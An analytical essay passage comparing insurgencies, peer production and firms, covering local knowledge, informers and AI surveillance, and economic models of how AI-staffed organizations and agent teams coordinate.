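Although their headline conclusions differ, Jordan and Price both found that old groups survive the loss of a leader. Jordan later attributed this to bureaucracy and popular support. A group with deputies and rules of succession can replace its leader as an army replaces a general. An American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Mullah Mansour, in May 2016, and the Taliban announced his successor within days. Shining Path, which had built itself around Abimael Guzmán, declined sharply after Peruvian police captured him in 1992. Surviving a leader's death is therefore poor evidence that a group has no hierarchy, and may be a sign that its hierarchy works well.

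### Afghanistan, Syria and Myanmar

Three recent wars make a useful comparison because in each the rebels faced a better-armed government.

| | Taliban, 2021 | Syrian rebels, December 2024 | Myanmar's resistance, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | One supreme leader, a leadership council and shadow governors | One group planned and led the main offensive | No common commander |
| Rivals | One serious rival, the local branch of Islamic State | The leading group had beaten or absorbed most rivals in its area | Many separate armies, some of which have fought each other |
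| Foreign support | Havens in Pakistan | Turkish troops shielded the rebels' territory | Little from most governments, and pressure from China |
| Result | Took the capital | Took the capital | Took large areas and lost some of them again |

The Taliban were less rigid than the table suggests. Local commanders had a lot of freedom, and many of the surrenders that ended the war were deals they made district by district. But the leadership published codes of conduct and appointed and removed provincial officials, and its envoys could negotiate with the United States for the whole movement. A project like Linux also leaves most work to contributors and reserves some decisions for the centre, but the Taliban punished people who disobeyed.

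Syria comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the rebels faced Assad throughout. In 2013 they were so divided that Krause opened his article with their infighting, in which one group killed another's commander. Over the next decade Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, defeated or absorbed most of its rivals in the north-western province of Idlib. It set up a civilian administration, trained its forces and coordinated allied groups from a joint command. Its offensive began on 27 November 2024, and Assad fled on 8 December.

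Even this victory was partly decentralized. Rebels in the south rose up on their own during the offensive and were among the first to reach Damascus. Assad was also in a much weaker position than in 2013. His soldiers were poorly paid, Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly weakened his ally Hezbollah. A more divided opposition might have beaten him too, though it is unclear who would have started the offensive.

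Myanmar is the best evidence that a dispersed insurgency can be effective. After the February 2021 coup, hundreds of local militias formed, some of them loyal to a parallel government of ousted politicians, and fought alongside decades-old ethnic armies. By late 2024 these forces had taken more ground than most observers had thought possible, and a study for the BBC estimated that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country.

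But the resistance has struggled to turn these gains into a victory. China tolerated the rebels' northern offensive in 2023, then pressured the groups along its border one at a time. After the return of Lashio, another northern army agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025 and promised to give up two towns. This fits Krause's argument that a divided movement gives foreign governments several ways to interfere. The military then held elections that excluded the party that had won in 2020, and its own party won in January 2026. At that point the resistance still held much of the country but was not close to taking the capital. The ethnic armies that made the largest gains, such as the Arakan Army in the west, are disciplined hierarchies.

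Three cases can't separate the effect of organization from the effect of the opponent's weakness, because the two governments that fell were also the two whose armies stopped fighting.

### Havens and hierarchies

Abdulkader Sinno, a political scientist who studied Afghanistan's wars, offers the best way to reconcile this evidence. He argues that only centralized groups can carry out complicated strategies, such as dividing their opponents, and make peace agreements that last. As a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly explains, a centralized group generally does better than a loose one if it controls a safe haven, but is more vulnerable without one because its enemies can more easily disrupt its coordination. Sinno thinks this explains how Afghanistan's wars have turned out since 1979, and how most wars in the Middle East and North Africa have ended since the Second World War.

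Strong groups can seize and hold territory, so a haven is partly a result of success, and some of Sinno's pattern may come from strong groups winning. But many havens came from neighbouring countries or geography, as in Pakistan, and Shapiro's trade-off gives an independent reason to expect the pattern.

In Algeria, French troops badly weakened the FLN's guerrillas in the countryside after their success in the city of Algiers. Meanwhile, a conventional FLN army grew in Tunisia and Morocco, where the French mostly couldn't attack it. When independence came in 1962, that army marched on Algiers, pushed aside guerrilla commanders who had fought inside the country, and put its own candidate in power.

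Guerrilla victories are therefore better evidence that insurgents win by building a rival hierarchy out of the opponent's reach than that they can win without one. Dispersion often helps rebels survive until they can build it, and Morocco shows that a divided movement can win when the opponent has higher priorities elsewhere. In a contest with an AI-staffed organization, a million unconnected people with AI assistants would be more like Iraq's insurgents in 2005 than like the Taliban. They might be very hard to eliminate, but to replace the organization they would probably need one of their own and a safe place to build it.

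## Local knowledge and whether a centre can collect it

Insurgents without a safe haven can still survive if the army looking for them doesn't know who they are. Their neighbours usually know, and the outcome of the war may depend on whether they tell the army. Linux and Wikipedia also draw on facts that people in one place know and people at a distant headquarters don't, such as why a certain laptop won't wake from sleep. Local knowledge is knowledge of particular circumstances that people on the spot hold and find hard to pass on. It is difficult for a rich, unified opponent to buy, but AI may make it much easier to collect.

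### Hayek's man on the spot

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could ever have enough, because the facts about wants, supplies and methods are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a few of them. If one mind knew them all, he argued, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic.

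Hayek granted that a committee of experts might collect most scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with more ordinary facts. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts go out of date quickly, and they are lost in statistics because a total lumps together things that differ in place or quality. A planner may learn that a region has 4,000 tonnes of coal without learning that half of it is cut off by a flooded road. Hayek concluded that the planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

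Hayek thought that prices give the "man on the spot" the information he needs beyond his local knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. Peer production mostly does without prices, but public bug lists and Wikipedia's "citation needed" tags partly fill the same role by showing strangers where a project needs help without requiring them to know much else about it.

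Hayek argued that much local knowledge couldn't be sent to a centre, and that no single mind could absorb it if it were. Both limits held for a planning board in 1945 that received typed totals. A computer that reads every delivery note doesn't need totals, so his argument is now strongest for knowledge that nobody writes down.

### Why users invent things

The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel (1994) made the idea measurable in *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving*. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. He cited David Teece's study of 26 projects that moved technology between countries. Even when both sides cooperated, moving the know-how took an average of 19% of a project's cost, with a range of 2% to 59%.

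Facts can be sticky, or hard to transfer, even when each one is easy to state. Von Hippel (2005), in *Users’ Low-Cost Innovation Niches*, describes a robot arm that used a camera to place chips on circuit boards. It worked in the developers' laboratory but kept failing in the factory. One failure happened because some of the factory's boards were light yellow, and the camera couldn't pick out the metal patterns against that colour. The developers had tested it only on green boards. Anyone at the factory could have told them about the yellow ones, but colour hadn't mattered until the developers decided to use a camera. Nobody at the factory knew that it now did, and the developers didn't know to ask.

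If knowledge is costly to move, people should tend to invent things where they already have the knowledge. Von Hippel and William Riggs checked this with 64 improvements to two types of scientific instrument:

| Type of improvement | Number | Made by users | Made by manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the instrument do something new | 17 | 82% | 18% |
| Better sensitivity, resolution or accuracy | 23 | 48% | 52% |
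| More convenient or reliable | 24 | 13% | 87% |

Users may develop new functions because they know what they want to do and can't, while manufacturers know how to build a reliable machine. But perhaps manufacturers leave new functions to users because they earn less from them. Ogawa tested this with 24 inventory systems that the electronics company NEC and the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven Japan had developed together. After allowing for expected profits, he still found that the chain did more of the design when its knowledge was harder to transfer. The correlation was 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match, which is fairly strong but comes from a single pair of companies.

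Von Hippel and two colleagues also surveyed 291 mountain bikers, of whom 19% had built new or modified equipment for themselves. One rider did tricks that required taking his feet off the pedals in mid-air, but the pedals spun and he couldn't find them again before landing. Only someone who could already do the trick would discover this problem, and he could test solutions during ordinary practice at no cost.

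AI should weaken some kinds of stickiness more than others. An agent that watched months of factory video, or asked the staff a thousand questions, would probably have found out about the yellow boards. It would have had more trouble finding out about the pedals, because people can only get that knowledge by trying the jump.

### Local knowledge in Linux and Wikipedia

Open-source software lets people use sticky knowledge, which is hard to transfer, without moving it. An engineer whose network card fails can examine both the fault and the source code on her own laptop, whereas a company selling closed software has to reconstruct the fault from her complaint. *Economics of Product Development by Users* (von Hippel, 1998) describes the general trade-off. Specialists get better with practice, which is a reason to send them every problem, but local information can be so hard to transfer that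 this outweighs the advantage of their skill.

Most of Wikipedia's editors don't write about where they live, so it is a weaker example than it seems, even though residents could use it to describe every town on earth. Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *On the "Localness" of User-Generated Content*, compared it with the photo-sharing site Flickr. For about 53% of Flickr users, the average distance between their home and the places they photographed was 100 kilometres or less. Only about 23% of the English Wikipedia's contributors lived that close, on average, to the places they wrote about. Editors, unlike photographers, don't have to visit a place to contribute. Hecht and Gergle could locate only editors without an account, through their internet addresses, so the figure for regular editors may be different.

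Local editors write little of Wikipedia's text about rural places. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Not at Home on the Range*, found that editors who specialized in the local area wrote over 37% of the text about urban places in the United States but less than 5% of the text about very rural ones. Bots and mass-editing tools, which mostly turn census tables into sentences, supplied more than 23% of the text in a typical article about a rural place, compared with 4.5% for an urban one. Wikipedia's editors also rated the rural articles lower. A study of 79 language editions by Sen and colleagues, announced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New paper*, found that how much locals contribute also varies with an area's wealth and the health of its press.

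Wikipedia requires published sources. A resident who remembers that the town's bridge closed in 1987 can't properly add the date until she finds a newspaper that printed it, and an AI model can read that newspaper too. Local knowledge therefore seems to explain less of Wikipedia's success than of Linux's. Wikipedia's volunteers mainly contribute judgment about published material, which an AI-staffed organization can get without asking residents.

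### Who tells the army

In a civil war, the knowledge that matters most is easy to put into words. A villager can name the man who planted the bomb, but may be killed for it. Von Hippel's definition of stickiness covers this case too, because it takes in the choices of the person who has the information, including whether to share it.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that whether civilians inform depends mostly on who controls their village, and less on which side they prefer. Where rebels are in full control, informers are very likely to be killed. Where the army is in full control, few rebels are left to denounce. Where the two are equally strong, both can punish informers but neither can protect them, so people keep quiet. Kalyvas therefore predicted that denunciations, and the targeted killings that follow them, would be most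 common where one side is stronger but lacks full control. Evidence from villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece with heavy fighting in 1943 and 1944, mostly fitted the prediction. He also found that people used denunciations to settle private quarrels, so an army that gets many tips still has to work out which are true.

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, models informing on rebels as an economic choice. Rebels choose how much violence to use, the government chooses a mixture of force and public services, and civilians choose whether to share what they know. Suppose a village expects to lose the government's clinic and road repairs if the rebels win. It values these services at 30 units and expects rebels to inflict 40 units of harm if it cooperates with the government, so it stays silent. If the government added a well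 worth 15 units, which the village would also expect to lose, the village would share what it knows. In this model, services reduce violence by giving civilians a reason to share information.

They tested it on Iraq with district-level military records of attacks and $2.6 billion of spending by American commanders on local projects. Commanders spent most where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison of districts makes aid look harmful. An early version of the paper allowed for this and found 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people for each dollar spent per head, as the economist Chris Blattman reported in *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?* At that rate, spending $300,000 in a district of 300,000 people would be associated with about six fewer incidents.

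The effect appeared only from 2007, when the United States had sent more troops, and only for small projects. Another $26 billion spent on larger projects had no detectable effect on local violence. Berman's slides *"Hearts, Minds" & Development* also report that announcing projects in the rural Philippines set off more violence, and that an early analysis of Afghanistan found no effect. Kalyvas's argument may explain the timing in Iraq, because a well gives people little reason to inform if no soldiers are near enough to protect them. The Iraq study measured attacks rather than tips, so it does not show directly that people informed.

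Evidence about phones supports that inference. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found in 2015 that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded, presumably in part because a villager could report a bomb without anyone seeing her talk to a soldier. The Taliban in Afghanistan seem to have drawn the same conclusion. From 2008 they threatened phone companies and blew up masts to get service switched off at night.

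### Why armies with more vehicles did worse

States used to be much better at defeating insurgents. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that great powers won nearly 81% of theirs before the First World War and 40% afterwards. The win rate for other states fell from 80% to 33%. These figures count compromises as failures, so rebels didn't necessarily win the rest outright.

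Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanization made it harder for armies to defeat insurgents. Until the First World War, armies got most of their food and fodder from local people, usually by force. Soldiers dealt with villagers constantly and so learned who was related to whom, who hated whom and who might change sides. A mechanized army gets its fuel and spare parts from home and uses many of its soldiers to keep the vehicles running. It passes through villages without learning much about them, which Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation", and so it punishes the wrong people and creates more rebels.

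This could help explain the long rise in the weaker side's success, most of which Arreguín-Toft's theory of strategy leaves unexplained. But nationalism, radio and the end of empires all arrived in the same century as the truck, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. To address this, Lyall and Wilson also tested their argument within each period. States were more likely to lose if they were more mechanized, were occupiers or faced opponents with foreign help. Rough terrain made no difference. They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004, the lightly equipped 101st Airborne around Mosul and the heavily armoured 4th Infantry around Tikrit. The lighter division was better at gathering information, but Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region and might have been hostile to any division.

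Later studies have complicated the finding. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relation between mechanization and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, though poorly informed armies would be expected to kill more of them. Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq and concluded that how commanders use their forces matters as well as the equipment they have.

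Even if Lyall and Wilson are right, their finding may be a poor guide to AI. A tank isolates its crew from local people, but an AI agent can speak the local dialect, talk to ten thousand shopkeepers at once and remember every conversation. The shopkeepers might not tell it the truth, however.

### A model of moving decisions to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask when AI would make it efficient for a headquarters to own and decide everything. In one of their examples, a chain of cafés has a headquarters and two managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can put effort into improving the chain. Contracts can't specify this effort, so people make it only to the extent that they expect to share in the results.

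The three divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each person according to what they add to every group they could join. A manager who owns her café can bargain for a larger share than one who owns nothing, because she could go on running it after a quarrel with headquarters. The larger share gives her more reason to put in effort.

Two numbers decide which arrangement is better:

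- λ (lambda), the coordination gain, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- α (alpha), local autonomy, is the share of her effort's value that a manager could realize alone, without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

A manager's incentive has one part that is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives

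λ > 1 + 3α

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so central ownership is better if coordination raises the value of a manager's effort by more than 60%. Central ownership can also be better somewhat below the threshold, because headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns more.

All this assumes that headquarters can know what the managers know. If, as Hayek supposed, the knowledge can't leave the manager's head and the ovens are useless without it, then headquarters may own both ovens, but when it strikes a deal with only one manager, the other oven produces nothing. There is then nothing to coordinate, so the gain λ drops out of the comparison. A manager's incentive beyond the shared part is 1/6 under central ownership, and 1/6 plus the value of her fallback if she owns the café, so local ownership is better however large λ is. Changing this one assumption reverses the model's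 result, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is changing whether it holds, since AI models can now learn from transcripts, sensors and sales records what only experienced people used to know.

The model fits a café chain much better than it fits Linux. In the model, each asset has a single owner, whereas every Linux contributor has a full copy of the code and loses nothing when someone else has one too. Its argument for local ownership also depends on the need to motivate people. An organization whose café managers were AI agents presumably wouldn't need to let them own the ovens to motivate them, so it might centralize well below the model's threshold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that some agents would still need their own authority, because nobody can foresee every situation they will meet.

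### How many cafés headquarters can follow

A headquarters that receives every fact may still be unable to digest them, and this was the other half of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by giving the chain N managers and letting headquarters process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten managers and α = 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.24, and the rest of the formula depends on N/K. The middle column below gives the resulting bar.

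| Cafés headquarters can process, out of ten | Bar for λ | Bar if the other cafés carry on without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

If headquarters can follow only two of the ten cafés, coordination must make effort more than six times as valuable to justify central ownership. If it can follow all ten, an increase of about a quarter is enough. An AI system that raised that number from two to ten would therefore justify central ownership in many industries, even if coordination became no more valuable.

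The formula assumes that headquarters and a café's manager produce nothing extra together when headquarters has no time for the café. A sensible owner would instead leave that manager alone and take a share of ordinary profits. The last column allows for this, and the bar then falls less steeply, from 2.2 to 1.24, as K rises from two to ten. More capacity still favours the centre, but the formula overstates the disadvantage of a human headquarters.

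### Shops, and the exceptions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with a program at headquarters that told each manager when to mix dough, which kinds to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and specialists there, rather than store managers, decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the sector's sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

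This fits the theory, but big chains also buy in bulk, import cheaply and borrow on better terms, and they were growing long before AI could process text. There is little evidence on AI itself. When Anthropic let a model run a small shop in 2025, the model made some absurd decisions and didn't turn a profit, though models have improved a great deal since.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise several objections to their own argument.

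- *Rare cases.* Models learn common patterns from data and do worse on situations that seldom occur. People often generalize better from one or two examples. Since the paper assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, they expect this advantage to shrink.
- *Delay.* A signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and as long again to come back, so a rover has to decide for itself. A drone in combat may have only milliseconds. This limit is physical and no AI will remove it, but it matters for few ordinary decisions.
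- *Law.* Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, competition law can block mergers, and professional licensing can keep a human in charge of a decision.
- *Preferences.* People may want a human judge or therapist even if a machine would do as well.

The last two seem the most durable, because better AI doesn't weaken them. But they depend on somebody enforcing the rules, and an organization that grows powerful enough may be able to change those rules.

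### Knowledge that travels outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts most of this reasoning but points out that it can also favour decentralization. In a franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is at headquarters, in marketing, supply chains and finance, while the local owner works from a manual. If AI can learn what headquarters knows, the owner can forecast demand and manage stock without paying for the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but think the gains from coordination would still favour the centre where the cafés depend on each other.

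Which way knowledge flows probably depends on who holds the data. Anyone with access to a good AI model can draw on skills described in textbooks and on the internet, but a chain's live sales figures and an AI company's conversations with its users stay inside those companies. Goldfarb's argument is therefore stronger for general business skill than for the facts of time and place that Hayek cared about.

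A centre that relies on other people's knowledge can also cause them to produce less of it. In the café model, a manager with no stake in the café has less reason to learn what her customers like, so headquarters has less to collect. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a related model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people who study a problem for themselves usually add to shared knowledge. If an AI agent does the work, they stop studying, and useful shared knowledge could gradually disappear. There is early evidence of something similar on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. The decline harms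 the volunteers' project first, and then AI companies, which train models on such answers.

### Cameras instead of informers

Governments that can't persuade people to inform have often tried to watch them instead, which used to be very expensive. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers for 16 million people. Most of the work was listening and reading, which AI can do cheaply. If ten million people each send thirty short messages a day, they produce about 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At ten cents per million tokens, a government could have a model read every message for $600 a day.

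There is some evidence that AI surveillance reduces protests. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Governments bought more after protests, and places that had bought more then saw fewer protests when the weather would normally have brought people out. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) argues more generally that gathering information in one place also makes it easier to gather authority there.

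Finding a few rebels among many civilians is much harder than discouraging a crowd. Suppose a region of ten million people contains 1,000 insurgents, and a program identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 insurgents and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will be insurgents. A second check with the same error rates would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about 1,000 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. An organization with enough agents to investigate 100,000 people might manage such a check, but a second program that reads the same phone records will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

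Police in Xinjiang, in western China, seem to have accepted mistakes in identifying opponents. Human Rights Watch took apart a police app there in 2019 and found that it treated using too much electricity, or avoiding the front door, as suspicious. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested 706 more. This suppressed resistance without solving what Kalyvas calls the identification problem, and it required huge numbers of police and officials as well as software. A weaker government that treated so many innocent people this way might have provoked an insurgency.

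The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers believed it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Israel was also watching Gaza very closely when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Hamas used cheap drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had had a detailed plan of the attack for more than a year and had dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. The centre had collected the knowledge it needed but misjudged it. An AI analyst might have taken the plan more seriously, but it could also have picked up the same assumption from the reports people gave it.

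People under surveillance also change what they say. The political scientist Eddie Yang has argued that repression spoils the data used to train AI, because citizens who fear punishment stop expressing dissent and a model trained on their messages doesn't learn to recognize it. Voluntary tips don't have this problem, since the informer wants the government to know.

A government that relies on tips has to give civilians a reason to cooperate, which is why it builds clinics and wells in Berman, Shapiro and Felter's model. Cameras can collect information without civilians' cooperation. If machines became good enough to replace informers, villagers would lose the most valuable thing they have to bargain with, and insurgents would lose the protection of neighbours who know who they are and choose to keep quiet.

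## How well organizations made of AI agents coordinate

Even if a headquarters could collect everything its workers and neighbours know, it would still have to get thousands of workers to act on that knowledge together. Human organizations do this badly, for reasons described in Coase's account of why firms stop growing and Brooks's account of how communication multiplies as teams grow. The companies that competed with Linux and Wikipedia had this problem, but an organization staffed by AI agents might not.

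### The case for AI firms

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people who picture advanced AI as a very smart assistant for everyone overlook what AI workers could do together simply because they are digital.

One advantage of AI workers is that a company can copy them. If it has one AI as good as its best engineer, it can run a million of them for the price of the computing. It can also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive, which would review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. Copies could also send each other their internal states instead of memos, and a central AI could absorb what all of them had learned, so there would be almost no miscommunication. Finally, the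 copies would all have the same goals, so Patel thought an AI firm wouldn't have a principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's.

Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he was imagining AI that can do almost anything a person can. He also didn't think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. A company's internal plans need the outside check of profits and losses, and a company that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. The principal-agent problem would also return at the top, because shareholders would know almost nothing about what the AI running their company was doing.

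The advantages are independent. A company could have a million excellent copies of an AI agent that are bad at dividing up a job, and they would work like separate freelancers.

### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built an economic model that keeps these abilities apart. Competence is how well a worker does the tasks. Coordination is how well workers build on what their colleagues do. In the model's main example, each member of a firm with m members produces

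L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y* − 1)

where

- L is the competence of the team;
- φ (phi) sets the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The example uses 1.75;
- y* is the members' average coordination. The last term combines the gain from building on colleagues' work, (1+m)^y*, with the loss from spreading attention over all of them, 1/(1+m).

If y* is below 1, the loss eventually outweighs the gains. Output per member rises while the firm is small, peaks, and then falls. The peak comes at

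m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

The table applies these formulas to a team with a competence of 1.

| Coordination (y*) | Best size | Output per member at the best size | Output per member in a firm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.96 | about 43 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1.05 | none | no peak | 8.1 |

Doubling the workers' competence doubles every output in the table but leaves the best organization size unchanged. Better coordination increases the best size at an accelerating rate. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.90 adds about ten members, and raising it from 0.96 to 0.99 adds about 130.

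The formula for the best size divides by zero at y* = 1, the coordination threshold. Above it, adding members raises output per member without limit, and Imas and colleagues call AI in this range "supercooperative". The increase can still be slow. At y* = 1.05, a firm that grows from a thousand agents to a million raises output per agent by only about 41%.

They think AI might cross the threshold for reasons similar to Patel's. People have limited attention, lose detail whenever they hand work over, and have their own careers to look after. Copies of one model share the same trained parameters and can give each other entire files and working notes.

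These results depend on the paper's assumptions, and the paper repeatedly warns that they aren't forecasts. It calls its formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and picks a value of φ to make the example concrete. The model also treats coordination as a trait of the workers, whereas the history of open projects suggests that it depends at least as much on the work. A best size of six seems far too small given that thousands of developers work on Linux, but those same developers would coordinate much worse if they were writing a novel.

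### Why people can still beat better AI

In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model defines competence as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which a low score pulls down sharply, so either agent alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5.

Suppose an AI scores 4 at both tasks. It is more than twice as competent as any of the six people, but a team of its copies has a competence of only 4, because every copy has the same weaknesses. If both teams have a coordination of 0.75, each person produces 13.8 units and each copy produces 11.0. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of mixed teams mosaic intelligence.

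Tests of individual skill can also miss people who make others more productive. Suppose the six specialists hire a coordinator who scores 1 at both tasks but has a coordination of 0.97. She would come last on a test of either task, but hiring her raises the team's total output from about 83 units to 91.

This is encouraging for dispersed groups, whose members differ a great deal, but their advantage disappears once the AI scores above 5 at both tasks and coordinates as well as the people do. It also depends on the assumption that there is only one kind of AI. A company could run several different models or train specialists, as Patel expected, and combine their different strengths.

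The AI can also undercut the people on price long before it reaches the threshold. In one version of the example, each person must be paid at least what a copy of the AI costs to run. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks becomes the cheaper producer when its coordination reaches about 0.85, and all twelve specialists in the economy lose their jobs at once.

That result doesn't apply straightforwardly to volunteers. The model includes firms and wages but not people who write code for pleasure, a gap Benkler also found in Coase's theory. A Wikipedia editor can keep editing even if a machine could do the job more cheaply.

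### How much the customers want

An organization past the threshold gains from size only if it can sell or use what it makes. The model therefore has a deep market, where buyers take any quantity at the going price, and a niche market, where they want at most 200 units.

Once AI passes the threshold, a single giant AI firm takes almost all of the deep market. With coordination at 1.05, a very large firm can double its output for about 94% more cost, so two rivals that split the market both have higher costs per unit than one firm would. With coordination at 0.75, doubling the output of a firm that is already far too big raises its total cost to about two and a half times what it was, so starting a second firm makes more sense. In the niche market, no firm can grow large enough to benefit much, and human teams survive.

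Firms may shrink again as coordination improves further, because if each agent produces more and demand is limited, fewer agents can meet it.

This suggests a rough way to sort the contests dispersed groups might face. An encyclopedia is arguably more like the niche market, since readers want one good article on each subject and gain little from a thousand. Drug discovery and the search for security flaws are more like the deep market, because more of either is nearly always useful. Imas and colleagues also expect obstacles to a single giant firm, including regulation, competition between AI providers, limited computing capacity and rigid supply contracts.

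### What happens when agents work in teams

Whether real agents are near the threshold has to be measured. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program combined their answers. In centralized teams, one agent assigned the work and checked it. In decentralized teams, the agents exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and messages between members. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total amount of computing.

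| Task | Team's result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a central coordinator |
| Web research | 9.2% better when agents worked as equals |
| Planning in a game | 39% to 70% worse for every kind of team |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on separately. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so the agents on a team have to keep explaining their work to each other. Benkler's condition that work should be modular seems to apply to agents too, as does Brooks's remark that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned.

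Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. So on a fixed set of tasks, the case for using a team weakens as models improve. But companies will presumably give better models harder work, which may keep teams useful.

Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. This supports having someone like a kernel maintainer, who can refuse bad work. But agents that worked as equals did well at web research, so the result doesn't show that one boss is always best.

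The comparison is unfair to teams in one respect, because it held total computing equal and did not count finishing sooner as an advantage. The formula the researchers fitted to their results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. The study first appeared in 2025, and agents have improved considerably since.

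Another experiment bears on Patel's claim that copies would rarely misunderstand each other. Suppose four agents are choosing between two suppliers. All four know a few minor points in favour of supplier A, but only one knows that A is about to go bankrupt. The group will choose correctly only if that agent speaks up and the others believe it. Psychologists have long used such puzzles, called hidden profiles, to show that human groups mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

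In 2026, Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. Groups of Anthropic's own Mythos 5 did so in about 85%, and Azhar and Warren couldn't explain why. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly nearly every time.

The experiment doesn't refute Patel, because its agents talked to each other, while he imagined copies that share their internal states. It does suggest that running many copies of a model isn't enough to make them pool what they know. But the single agent's success is good news for AI-staffed organizations. Unlike a committee of people, they can skip the meeting when all the evidence fits into one agent's working memory.

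The best way to organize agents may also be very different from the way people organize offices. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) simulated 8,000 tasks under seven kinds of organization and ran real agents on jobs such as repairing software and reviewing contracts. Organizations that copied human teams often did worse than those in which every agent could inspect the same lasting record, because each handoff from planner to worker to reviewer lost detail. Colfer and Baldwin found much the same about open-source projects.

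### Cheating that spreads

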